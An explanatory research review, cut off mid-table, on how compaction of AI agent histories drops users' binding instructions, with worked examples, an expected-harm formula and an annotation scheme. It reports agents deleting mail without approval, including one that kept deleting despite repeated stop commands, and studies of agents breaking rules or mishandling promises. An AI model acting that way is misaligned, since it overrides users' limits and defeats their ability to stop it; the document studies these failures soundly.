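# Measuring harmful omissions when language models summarize agent histories

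## How an agent's history is replaced by a summary

Compaction replaces the older part of an AI agent's working record with something shorter, usually a summary written by a language model, so that the agent can keep working. Agents that work for hours do this routinely. The summary generally keeps enough for the agent to resume its task, but it can leave out an instruction about how to do the task, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", and the agent then continues without it. In 2026, several research groups set out to measure how often this happens and what consequences it has.

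A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once, which is around 128,000 for many models that anyone can download and a million for several of the newest commercial ones. The model retains nothing between requests, so each request must include all the information it needs.

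An agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like search a mailbox, run a command or edit a file, then choose its next step based on the result. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and controls what text the model sees. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes this cycle for Pi, a coding agent the company makes. Each request to the model contains a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), definitions of the tools, and the conversation so far. When the model replies with a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The agent history consists of the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and the tool results. It grows with every step, and once it no longer fits in the model's context window, the request fails.

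Very little of that history is the user's own words. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a sample session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which the user's opening request takes up 45 tokens and the first file the agent reads takes up 2,400. For their experiments in *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled tool-using histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only nine of the 120 or so turns in each history came from a user.

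An invented session shows what is at stake. A user has asked an agent to tidy an inbox, answer routine letters and keep track of bills. After a few hours the history stands at 100,000 tokens, nearly all of it the text of emails. Scattered through it are four sentences, three from the user and the last from the agent:

- "do not delete anything until I confirm"
- "copy Dana on every reply to the landlord"
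- "you may unsubscribe from newsletters, except the school's"
- "I will send the list of unpaid invoices by Friday"

These are binding statements, meaning obligations, prohibitions, conditional permissions or commitments that should govern what the agent does later. A commitment is something the agent itself has promised, like the list of invoices. The four together take up roughly 40 tokens, or 0.04 percent of the history.

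### One compaction, step by step

The harness first checks the length of the history. Wang and colleagues write the trigger for compaction as ℓ(H) ≥ α·L, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window and α is the fraction of the window at which the harness acts. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) put the usual value of α at 0.90 to 0.95 in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. With α = 0.9 and a window of 128,000 tokens, compaction starts at 115,200 tokens. Some systems use a fixed count. The default is 150,000 tokens in the developer service documented in Anthropic's *Compaction*, and 100,000 in the software kit covered in Anthropic's *Context editing*. Suppose the inbox agent runs on a harness with the 100,000-token default.

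When the history reaches 100,000 tokens, the harness passes it to a compactor, which here means a model and a prompt that tells it what to write. Pi does this in a separate request, where it replaces the usual system prompt for an expert coding assistant with one for a summarization assistant. It can also use a different model from the one doing the work. Anthropic's kit adds the summarization prompt to the end of the conversation as a user message, and the working model summarizes its own session unless the developer chooses another model.

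The summary then replaces the history. In Anthropic's worked example, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens is reduced to a single message of two or three thousand tokens. Pi instead keeps about the last 20,000 tokens word for word, which Earendil estimates at 5 to 20 turns, and summarizes only what came before them. The next request contains the system prompt, the tool definitions, the summary, any recent turns the harness has kept, and the user's next message.

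For the inbox session, the summary might read (also invented): "Goal: clear the inbox. 412 messages read and sorted into keep, archive and delete. Reply to landlord drafted. Next: delete the 230 promotional messages, then send the reply." An agent could work competently from this summary, but it would delete the 230 messages without asking and send the landlord the reply without copying Dana. Nothing in its new context would indicate that either action was wrong.

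The original history may still exist after compaction. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, compaction changes only the input that the model sees, and the agent program keeps every message, according to the institute's guide, *Compaction*. An evaluator can therefore compare the summary with the full history. The working model has only the summary, unless the harness gives it a way to look things up.

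A long job goes through compaction many times. When Salle and colleagues set the trigger at 160,000 tokens, the OpenAI models they tested compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Inspect, for example, keeps the existing summary and summarizes only what has happened since. If the first summary omits Dana, no later compactor reads the sentence about her. A larger context window delays the first compaction but doesn't change how it works. Anthropic says the process in Claude Code is the same with a million-token window.

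### Other ways to shorten a history

Most harnesses summarize by default, but "compaction" also covers several other methods. The crudest keeps the recent turns and drops the rest. Wang and colleagues tested a version that keeps the last five turns, and Inspect offers one that keeps 80 percent of the conversation's messages. With this method, whether a binding statement is kept depends only on when someone made it.

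Another method clears old tool results and keeps the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's version removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent tool uses by default, and replaces each removed result with a line of placeholder text, so the model can see that something is missing. A summary doesn't mark what it leaves out. Clearing would preserve all four statements in the inbox session, since none of them is in a tool result. But it can free only the space that tool results occupy, so harnesses often combine it with summarizing.

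Token deletion removes individual tokens and leaves the rest of the original wording in place. Wang and colleagues tested one example, LLMLingua-2, a small classifier that labels each token as one to keep or delete.

OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item, which its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The item carries earlier state and reasoning forward for the model, but developers cannot read it to check whether a condition such as "until I confirm" is still there. They can only find out by watching what the agent does next.

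### Which text the harness protects

Some text never depends on the summary. The harness sends the system prompt afresh with every request, and it can reload certain files from disk once the compaction is over. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is unusually explicit about this:

| Text | After a compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| Project instructions in the main CLAUDE.md file | Harness reloads them from disk |
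| Automatic memory (the agent's notes from earlier sessions) | Harness reloads it from disk |
| Rules that apply only to certain files or folders | Missing until the agent opens a matching file again |
| Files the agent recently read or edited | Harness re-reads up to five; a file over 5,000 tokens returns as a path only |
| User messages, agent replies, other tool results | Present only as far as the summary restates them |

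The items in the protected rows all have a copy outside the conversation. A condition that the user types halfway through a session has no such copy, and neither does a promise that the agent makes in a reply. Anthropic advises moving a rule that must persist into the main CLAUDE.md file, which suits coding conventions better than conversational remarks, such as one about a landlord.

Harnesses differ in which messages they keep when they summarize, so a sentence that is preserved in one can be lost in another. Inspect preserves the input messages, which set the task. In OpenCode, the open-source coding agent that Salle and colleagues used, the task's rules were in the first user message and survived a compaction only if the summary repeated them.

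Tools also differ in how they handle memory. Claude Code reloads its automatic memory, as the table shows. Inspect can warn the model shortly before a compaction to save important information to memory files. Afterwards, it clears the saved content from the history and leaves a note of what the model saved. An instruction saved to such a file survives compaction but doesn't affect the agent until the agent reads the file.

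### Two compaction prompts

What the summary keeps from outside the protected rows depends a good deal on what the compactor is prompted to include. Wang and colleagues print two widely used prompts in full in their appendix, and the two differ in what they tell the compactor to include.

Anthropic's default prompt is one short paragraph. It instructs the model to write a summary that provides continuity, so that work on the task can continue when the raw history is no longer available, and to include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention constraints. A model could reasonably decide that a prohibition on deleting is helpful to know, but the three examples in the prompt all concern finishing the task, and a summary with no binding statements would fully satisfy the wording.

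The Pi prompt is a form with headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. Under the second heading, the compactor must list "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user", or write "(none)". Three of the four statements in the inbox session clearly belong there. The user never mentioned the fourth, the promise about the invoices, so it has no obvious place under that heading, though the compactor might list it under next steps if it takes it for a task. The prompt also requires exact file paths, function names and error messages, while telling the compactor to keep every section concise. It doesn't require the same exactness for the user's conditions, so the compactor may shorten "do not delete anything until I confirm" to "be careful with deletions" without breaking any of the form's rules.

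Anthropic has published another prompt that covers more than either of these. The default prompt in its software kit calls for any constraints the user specified and "any promises made to the user". But for most purposes, Anthropic recommends the server-side service, which uses the short paragraph, over the kit.

Developers can replace the default prompt with their own. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests doing so when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, which is sensible advice for a developer who has noticed the loss. Including a heading for constraints in the prompt does not guarantee that the summary will keep them. Across the compactors that Wang and colleagues tested, some of them with the Pi prompt, only 17 percent of users' standing instructions survived on average.

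### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment and safety research in Meta's superintelligence group. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can act on email, calendars and files. Yue told the agent to look through an inbox and propose emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, for weeks according to Goldman (2026). Yue wrote that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost the original instruction during the compaction (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

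Yue's screenshots show the agent running one command after another to delete old mail, one of which contained a comment with the words "nuclear option". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent from a phone what it was doing, told it not to, then told it twice to stop, the second time in capitals. The agent kept deleting mail until Yue ran to the Mac mini it was running on and stopped it there. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the loss as "a huge chunk" of the emails.

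Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reported that the first post got close to 10 million views within two weeks and that the incident was discussed on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

The case fits the mechanism closely. The instruction was an ordinary user message, so the harness had no copy to reload, and the trial could not have exposed the problem because the test inbox was too short to trigger a compaction. But the diagnosis is Yue's own, and neither the posts nor the press accounts include the compactor's summary. OpenClaw uses the Pi prompt, according to Wang and colleagues. If Yue's installation did too, the instruction disappeared even though the prompt's form had a heading for it. The compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's messages telling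 it to stop, which were all sent after the deletions had begun. Wang and colleagues later reproduced the central part of the story, deletion without approval after a compaction, using a laboratory inbox and the Pi prompt.

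## What makes an omission harmful

An omission is harmful if it could make the agent behave worse. A summary that cuts 100,000 tokens to 3,000 discards 97 percent of the text, and most of that loss is intended. The inbox agent, for example, doesn't need the wording of 412 emails once it has sorted them. A measure that counted everything missing from the summary would therefore mostly count text the agent doesn't need.

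An omission, in this narrower sense, occurs when the history contains a binding statement that a reader of the compacted history can't recover. A paraphrase is enough to preserve the statement, so "get the user's approval before any deletion" would do for "do not delete anything until I confirm". Several other faults can leave the agent just as badly informed, and the table shows how each might affect the deletion ban.

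| What the summary has about the ban | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Omission | The agent has no reason to wait |
| "Be careful with deletions" | Weakening | Careful deletion looks permissible |
| "Do not send anything until the user confirms" | Misbinding | The agent waits before sending, but not before deleting |
| "The user has confirmed the deletions" | Fabrication | The agent appears to have permission |
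| "Never delete anything" | Stricter than the original | The agent refuses even after the user confirms |

A reader can catch a fabrication by checking each sentence of the summary against the history. To find an omission, the reader has to list the binding statements in the history and look for each one in the summary.

### Present, sound and correctly bound

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, requires every applicable policy to be present, sound and correctly bound in the text that a model sees just before it acts. In the paper's example, an agent maintains a code repository and may not delete release files unless "verification Z" succeeds. Comments and logs pile up until the harness drops or shortens the rule.

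A policy is present if it appears in the summary in some form. It is sound if the summary's version permits nothing that the original forbids. A paraphrase can be sound, but "cleanup artifacts when appropriate" is not, because it allows deletion without the verification that the original requires. A policy is correctly bound if it keeps the same actor, object, action, condition and evidence. If the summary makes deletion depend on a different verification, the policy is present but misbound. Santos-Grueiro found less experimental evidence of misbound policies than of missing or unsound ones.

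Soundness concerns what a rule permits, but it also applies to obligations. The rule "Copy Dana on every reply to the landlord" forbids replying to the landlord without copying Dana, but a summary that reads "Dana may want to see landlord emails" permits such a reply.

Santos-Grueiro separately measures rules that become stricter after compaction and treats them as a loss of usefulness. An agent that never deletes anything breaks no rule, but it also leaves the inbox untidied after the user has approved the deletions. The separate measure is worth having because, without it, a compactor could get a perfect safety score by turning every condition into a flat ban.

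All of this describes the text but doesn't show what the agent will do with it. In Santos-Grueiro's behavioural test, none of the 90 runs produced an unsafe action, including those with missing or damaged policies.

### Four conditions for harm

For a missing statement to cause harm, four things have to be true:

- The statement was still in force when the harness compacted the history.
- An occasion to violate it will arise.
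- The agent would not behave well anyway.
- The agent will not recover the statement from somewhere else.

Wang and colleagues treat a user's instruction as binding until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. But events can also end a rule without anyone saying so. *TRACE* (2026), a method for managing the memories of groups of agents, separates explicit revocation from cases where a later observation removes something an earlier statement depended on. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later conversation about trains doesn't cancel an existing itinerary. If Dana moves out of the flat halfway through the inbox session, two careful annotators could disagree about whether the agent should still copy Dana on replies to the landlord. Salle and colleagues told their annotating model to leave out revoked and superseded constraints,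 and to keep doubtful ones but mark them as low-confidence so that a person could decide.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested whether a lost rule leads to violations only when the agent has an occasion to break it. In simulated workplaces, including a mailbox, they varied whether the agent's context contained the rule and whether the agent had a tool it could use to break the rule. With the rule missing and no such tool, there were no violations in 300 runs. With the tool available, the violation rate was 9 percent when the rule was intact and 55 percent when it was missing. The zero follows from the design, since an agent can't delete a message without some means of deleting it, but it illustrates that a lost rule does nothing by itself. However, no one can be sure at the moment of compaction whether an occasion will come. In the real coding sessions that Salle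 and colleagues studied, 24 of 48 dropped constraints never came up again.

Agents also behave well some of the time without instruction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models nine tasks, each ending in a request that a rule prohibited. Models that had never seen the rule still complied with it in 53 percent of runs. These defaults may be unreliable, however, because the summary itself may change them. One model, DeepSeek-V4, broke the rules in 59 percent of runs (16 of 27) after compaction and in 37 percent (10 of 27) when it had never seen them. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while discarding the rule. This is plausible, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

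The last condition is whether the agent can recover the omitted information. Salle and colleagues argue that agents do well on coding benchmarks after compaction because most of what they need is in files they can read again, unlike a rule given only in conversation. But an agent may not look at a copy even when one is available. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to the record it came from, and let them open two records before making a business decision. One memory stated a prohibition that a newer record had withdrawn. The agents opened the record linked to that memory in about one run in five, and in the main experiment 77 percent of decisions followed the outdated prohibition. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups to open the right record, only 5 of 150 decisions did not match the current record.

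Those agents had a line of text that mentioned the prohibition. An agent whose summary omits a rule entirely has even less reason to look for it. Letting agents open more records does help. In a later experiment, Nakayashiki found that agents chose the critical record in 17 percent of runs when they could open two of the six, and in 89 percent when they could open four.

### A formula for expected harm

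The conditions can be combined into one estimate:

expected harm = chance of an occasion × (chance of violation if lost − chance of violation if kept) × severity

Both chances in the parentheses assume that the occasion arises. Subtracting the second removes the violations that would have happened even with a perfect summary. Good defaults and recoverable copies both make a violation less likely if the statement is lost. Severity is how bad a violation would be, on whatever scale the evaluator chooses, and it is zero if the statement is no longer in force. The evaluator has to judge severity, as clinicians do when they weight the importance of findings missing from a medical summary.

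Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deletion ban has a 50 percent chance of mattering later. The agent would violate it 40 percent of the time if the summary omitted it and never if the summary kept it, and an unapproved deletion has a severity of 100. The expected harm of omitting the ban is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0) × 100 = 20. Now suppose a formatting preference is certain to matter later. The agent would ignore it 90 percent of the time if the summary omitted it and 10 percent of the time if the summary kept it, and the severity is 1. The expected harm of omitting the preference is 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.8. Omitting the ban therefore causes 25 times as much expected harm, even though a formatting lapse is far more likely. A count of missing statements would treat the two omissions as equal.

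The formula covers a single occasion. If the agent ignores the formatting preference at the same rate across thirty reports, the expected harm rises to 24, which is more than the expected harm of losing the ban. Few users would give up the ban to keep the formatting preference. Either the severity scale is too compressed or small annoyances shouldn't simply add up, and an evaluator has to decide which.

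Experiments can measure the term in parentheses. Chen defines the damage as the rise in violations when the same request follows a compacted history instead of the full one. But compaction changes much more than the rule, so a cleaner comparison uses two summaries that differ only in whether they include the rule. Chen did this with one model, GLM-5.1, and found violations in 60 percent of runs without the rule and none with it. In four of their simulated workplaces, Ying and colleagues found violations in 87 percent of runs without the rule and none with it. They had picked settings that produced many violations and put the agents under time pressure, so 87 percent is probably near the top of the range.

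Less controlled studies found smaller differences. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory inbox, the agent deleted mail without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the instruction and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it, a difference of 29 percentage points. In Salle and colleagues' coding sessions, agents violated 29 percent of the dropped constraints that came up again and 19 percent of the preserved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

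### Testing the definition

Suppose the user banned a deletion but later wrote "go ahead and delete them". A summary can now omit the ban without harm, but if it keeps the ban and omits the later permission, the agent will keep refusing to do what the user wants. The inventory therefore needs to list revocations as well as rules.

An outdated permission can do more damage than an outdated ban. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five agent-memory systems with pairs of policies. In one pair, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the replacement prohibited this. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the policy text, which didn't show which policy was current. A summary that kept both policies but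 lost their order could cause the same mistake, so a higher retention rate isn't always an improvement.

By the formula, omitting a rule that the model follows unprompted does almost no harm, however bad a violation would be. One of Chen's rules, for example, prohibited disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction produced no violations of it in any of the seven models, but raised violations of a rule against emailing people outside the company by 62 percentage points. Across all nine tasks, violations rose by 50 points for organizations' own rules and 6 points for general safety norms.

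That conclusion needs some caution because each task had only 21 compacted runs, and zero violations in 21 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent. If an occasion arises half the time and the severity is 100, the expected harm could still be 6.5. Compaction also raised violations of two other safety rules, by 14 points for destroying a production database and 10 for reading a secret key. An evaluator could reasonably give such losses less weight, but shouldn't leave them out.

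Omitting a rule from the summary does no harm if the rule is also in a file that the harness reloads after every compaction, as Claude Code does with the main CLAUDE.md file. If the agent has to decide to open the file, the omission does some harm, but less than if the rule were not in a file at all. Suppose the agent opens the file one time in five, roughly the rate at which Nakayashiki's agents checked the critical record, and always obeys the rule after reading it. The chance of violating the deletion ban then falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and the expected harm from 20 to 16.

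*A chain of faithful summaries.* Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe an invented case from commercial insurance. The company requires an underwriter to review any account flagged for referral before it issues cover. A broker's submission contains five facts that matter:

- a class code that is ambiguous and could mean very different rates
- a sprinkler certificate that no one has verified
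- a large earlier loss, marked as under investigation
- a gap between the client's previous insurers
- a note about pending litigation

The first summary drops the certificate because outside data supplies a fire-protection class. The second drops the insurance gap and the litigation because neither affects the rating formula. It also reports the loss as $180,000 without the words "under investigation". The last keeps only the ambiguous class code. An underwriter reads the last summary carefully and accepts the account, although the original submission supported referring it. Each summary is faithful to its source text. In the example's illustrative scores, each step drifts by at most 0.08, which is within tolerance, but the total drift from the original is 0.19.

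This case is awkward for a definition built on binding statements, because none went missing. The company's rule was in place and the review happened, but the facts that the decision depended on were lost. Retention would look perfect if the inventory listed only rules, so it also needs to include the facts that bear on each rule. Santos-Grueiro's definition of correct binding allows for this by including the condition and the evidence. In the inbox session, the equivalent would be a summary that kept the ban and noted that the user had confirmed some deletions, but left out that the confirmation covered only newsletters.

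The case also shows why evaluators should compare a summary with the original history. A checker given only the previous summary can't detect what an earlier one lost. Kurady and colleagues consider requiring every summary to preserve the decision, but that would mean deciding the case twice at each step. They instead propose keeping the original submission and deriving the decision from it again before committing. For a working insurer, this could cost nearly as much as not automating the decision. An evaluator who already has the full history can rederive the decision much more easily.

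### Judging harm before it happens

An annotator who compares a summary with a history can't see what the user will ask for next, so they can't be sure which omissions will cause harm. Separating the loss of information from its consequences partly solves this problem, because the annotator can already check whether the summary contains a given statement. Salle and colleagues told their model judge to mark a constraint as dropped even if the remaining work seemed unlikely to involve it, because later work might, and the agent would then have no way to know about the constraint.

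The agent's tools also limit what it could do next. Santos-Grueiro counts a policy as applicable before the model acts if it would apply to any action the model could take in response to the request. By that standard, a deletion ban applies whenever the agent has a deletion tool, and the annotator doesn't have to predict whether the agent will use it. This includes some rules that will never matter, so the formula still needs the chance of an occasion.

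The estimate of that chance can be rough. In the worked example, the deletion ban outranks the formatting preference as long as its chance of mattering is above 2 percent, so an annotator who can't tell a 30 percent chance from a 70 percent one would still put the two in the right order. Rough estimates become a problem when two statements have similar severity. It would then help to know how often each kind of statement comes up again in real sessions. The outcome of a single session is less useful, because if nobody mentions deletion again, that shows only that the occasion didn't arise this time.

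### Why salience is a poor substitute

A model's idea of importance is close to what determines the contents of a summary. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, inferred what 13 models treat as salient from what they kept as their summaries got shorter. The models largely agreed with each other, but their priorities correlated only weakly with people's judgments of importance. Asking a model to weight omissions by importance would be simpler, but it would tend to give too little weight to the compactor's mistakes, and using a judge from a different company wouldn't help much.

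Selecting content by salience also tends to keep what is relatively safe to lose. In the coding sessions, compaction dropped 6 percent of the users' feature requirements, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of limits on what to touch. An agent can often work out a feature requirement from the code it has already written. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs constraints only to continue the task correctly.

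Research in finance shows that content with low salience can decide an outcome even when no instructions are involved. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models read company filings and earnings calls and judged whether the outlook was negative, neutral or positive. For the filings, the judgment changed 31.5 percent of the time when models read a summary instead of the source, compared with 7 percent when they reread the source. The compressor was told to keep the most material facts, and caveats, comparisons and other context fell from 25 percent of the facts in the source to 9 percent in the summary.

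When the researchers added the missing context back, the original judgment returned in 37 percent of the cases where it had changed. Adding the same number of other missing facts restored it in 16 to 19 percent. A changed judgment isn't necessarily a worse one, and the readers were models rather than analysts. Still, the compressor had dropped some of the facts that the judgment depended on. Lee and colleagues cut the rate of changed judgments on filings from 31.5 to 21.2 percent by prompting the compressor to keep the qualifiers needed to interpret each point, without giving it more space.

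## Obligations, prohibitions and commitments as units to annotate

An annotator listing the binding statements in a history must decide which sentences count, where one statement ends and the next begins, and what to record about each. Annotators who decide differently will report different losses for the same summary. They can borrow much of what they need from logicians, lawyers and linguists, who have long worked on similar questions.

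### Four kinds of binding statement

Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission, and its modern form dates from a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. It has three basic notions, and any one of them is enough to define the other two. Write O(a) for an obligation to do a, F(a) for a prohibition on a, P(a) for permission to do a, and ¬ for "not". Then:

F(a) = O(¬a)

P(a) = ¬O(¬a)

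A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition. An inventory should still label obligations and prohibitions separately, because agents break them in different ways. An agent breaks a ban on deleting as soon as it deletes something. It can break an obligation by doing nothing until the occasion or deadline has passed, which leaves no suspicious action for a reviewer to find.

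An explicit permission matters in practice, even though under this definition an agent may do anything that nobody has forbidden. Without one, a cautious agent would ask before unsubscribing the user from anything. A conditional permission allows an action only in some circumstances or for some objects, like the user's permission to unsubscribe from newsletters other than the school's.

Conditional permissions are easy to confuse with prohibitions. "You may delete once I confirm" does not logically forbid deleting earlier, although most listeners would treat it the same as "do not delete anything until I confirm". If an annotator records the user's ban as a conditional permission, the ban is missing from the inventory before anyone checks the summary. It is safer to record the prohibition, with the confirmation as the condition that ends it.

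Commitments differ from obligations and prohibitions in who makes them. In 1976 the philosopher John Searle distinguished directives, with which a speaker tries to get a listener to do something, from commissives, which commit the speaker to doing something. The first three inbox statements are directives from the user, while "I will send the list of unpaid invoices by Friday" is a commissive from the agent.

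The computer scientist Munindar Singh described commitments between software agents in a form that researchers still use. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) writes this form as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The invoice promise becomes C(agent, user, true, list sent by Friday), where "true" means the promise is unconditional.

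Naming the creditor in the formula is useful because the creditor can cancel the promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply Singh's account to assistants that serve a whole team. They give the power of release to the creditor, anyone the creditor names, and anyone the operator's policy authorizes. Rank alone doesn't confer this power. If an assistant has promised Alice to book a room, her manager can't cancel the promise unless Alice has named the manager or the operator's policy allows it.

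### A record for each statement

A record with fixed fields makes it possible to check a summary point by point. Here it is for the inbox session:

| Field | Deletion ban | Copying Dana | Newsletters | Invoice list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Prohibition | Obligation | Conditional permission | Commitment |
| Who is bound, and to whom | Agent, to user | Agent, to user | Agent, to user | Agent, to user |
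| Action | Delete | Copy Dana | Unsubscribe | Send |
| Object | Anything | Replies to the landlord | Newsletters | List of unpaid invoices |
| Condition | Until the user confirms | Whenever the agent replies | Not the school's | None |
| Deadline | None | When each reply goes out | None | Friday |
| Scope | This inbox | Every reply | This inbox | Once |
| Source | User message | User message | User message | Agent reply |
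| Status | In force | In force | In force | Not yet done |

The fields for the party bound, action, object and condition cover most of what Santos-Grueiro requires for a policy to be correctly bound. The other fields help with statements that recur, expire or change.

Filling in the table shows which details still need to be settled. "Anything" could mean emails alone or also contacts and calendar entries, and the annotator has to choose a reading before seeing the summary. "Friday" needs a calendar date, because a summary that still says "by Friday" a week later points to the wrong day. The newsletter sentence needs two records, one for the permission and one for a prohibition on unsubscribing from the school's newsletter. Omitting the permission would make the agent ask unnecessarily, while omitting the prohibition could lead to a family no longer receiving school notices. Salle and colleagues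 told their annotating model to split compound instructions in the same way.

An agent's replies can also create duplicates. If the user writes "copy Dana on every reply to the landlord" and the agent answers "Will do", the history contains both an obligation and a commitment to do the same thing. They belong in one record with two sources. Otherwise a summary that left out the instruction would lose two points for one omission.

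An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows why the creditor and the status need separate entries. In a scripted team chat, an assistant promised a colleague (the creditor) to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once an agenda was final. Someone then cancelled the request. Some models dropped the promise when the person cancelling had no right to do so, and others carried it out after the creditor had cancelled.

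The researchers then gave the models accurate notes about the promise. Notes naming the creditor reduced the first mistake but not the second, which became more frequent in three of the four models. Only notes that also recorded the cancellation reduced the second mistake. A likely reason is that a note describing a promise without its cancellation reminds the model to keep it. A summary that includes every promise but leaves out what happened to each one could have the same effect.

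### Contracts, email and dialogue

Contracts provide the most detailed evidence of whether annotators can agree on obligations and prohibitions. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) presents LexDeMod, a dataset built from 23 lease contracts. Crowd workers who had passed a ten-question test labelled 7,092 sentences, mostly from the point of view of the tenant or the landlord. The label depends on the viewpoint because "Tenant shall pay the rent" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord.

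Three workers independently labelled part of the test data. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, like Cohen's kappa, but also works with more than two annotators.

| Label | Meaning for the named party | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Must have or do something | 0.82 |
| Permission | May have or do something | 0.82 |
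| No obligation | Need not have or do something | 0.76 |
| Entitlement | Has a right to have or do something | 0.68 |
| Prohibition | Must not have or do something | 0.44 |
| No entitlement | Has no right to have or do something | 0.41 |

The average, including sentences with no label, was 0.65, which is respectable for legal prose. But prohibitions were near the bottom at 0.44, and their loss tends to worry users of agents most. The test set had only 64 labelled prohibitions, so this figure is less certain than the one for obligations.

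The two lowest scores may share a cause. "Shall have no right to" is one of the most common phrases that workers marked as "no entitlement", yet the researchers' own keyword list for a simpler, rule-based classifier puts "shall have no right" under prohibition. Users of agents make similarly ambiguous statements. For example, "I haven't said you can delete those" could be a ban or a remark about what the user has approved so far.

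One disputed sentence closely resembles the inbox ban. Under it, no further changes could be made to some building plans without written approval from both landlord and tenant. One worker called this a prohibition on the landlord, another saw no duty for the landlord, and the researchers sided with the second. The sentence doesn't specify who must not make changes. An inventory for an agent avoids some of this trouble because most instructions obviously bind the agent.

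Workers agreed more closely on which words expressed the duty (alpha 0.71). These words were more varied than a keyword search allows for. "Shall" accounted for 45 percent of them and appeared under four of the six labels, and a fifth of the marked phrases had no modal verb, using words like "agrees" instead.

Research on contracts also provides a method for ranking binding statements by importance. In *What to Read in a Contract?*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) first asked annotators to rate the importance of sentences from 0 to 5, but agreement was poor. They switched to best-worst scaling, in which a lawyer sees four sentences from a lease and picks the most and least important for one party. Each answer shows which sentence is more important in five of the six pairs. Three lawyers worked through 4,950 sets of four, and scores computed from two halves of their answers had a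 rank correlation of 0.66.

For tenants, the lawyers rated prohibitions more important than obligations in 54 percent of comparisons and more important than entitlements in 61 percent. For landlords, entitlements ranked highest. The lawyers had no definition of importance, but they later mentioned weighing the size of a liability and the probability of the event behind it. These correspond to severity and the chance of an occasion in the formula for expected harm.

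In 2004, William Cohen, Vitor Carvalho and Tom Mitchell proposed labelling each email with a verb, such as "request", "commit" or "deliver", and a noun, such as "meeting" or "data". These labels show that an email contains a promise, but not what the sender promised or by when. They would help an annotator find candidates for the inventory, but the annotator would still have to fill in the record.

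The international standard for annotating dialogue, ISO 24617-2, works on smaller stretches of conversation. It separates commissive acts, such as promises and offers, from directives, such as requests and instructions, and has a qualifier for conditional acts. It also links a reply to the act it answers. That link shows what a speaker who says "Will do" has agreed to do, and a summary that kept the reply without the request would lose this information. However, the standard classifies what a speaker did at one moment, so it has no field for whether a promise is still open a hundred turns later.

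### Three taxonomies from 2026

Researchers studying agents' memories have mostly devised their own categories. Wang and colleagues sort users' standing instructions by what they govern:

- *Action:* what the system may do, such as drafting messages but not sending them
- *Information:* what it may reveal or pass to a tool, such as a phone number
- *Process:* how it reaches an answer, such as searching the web first
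- *Preference:* which of several equally good options it picks, such as metric units
- *Output:* the form of the reply, such as writing numbers as words

These types don't show whether an instruction restrains the agent or frees it. Two of the researchers' examples are Action constraints, though one tells the system to make changes without asking for confirmation and the other tells it to wait for a go-ahead before any change. If a summary drops the first, the user has to answer some needless questions, but dropping the second can lead to a deletion nobody approved. Adding the kind from the record (obligation, prohibition and so on) would distinguish them.

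In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) sort all of an agent's knowledge, including ordinary facts, into types by how much damage each item can tolerate. They developed the types from files that programmers write to configure coding agents, and human annotators labelled 2,000 items from such files.

| Type | Example | Acceptable loss | Share of items |
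|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | "Never prescribe contraindicated drugs" | None | 12% |
| Procedure | A test command to run before merging code | Rewording, if the steps still work | 29% |
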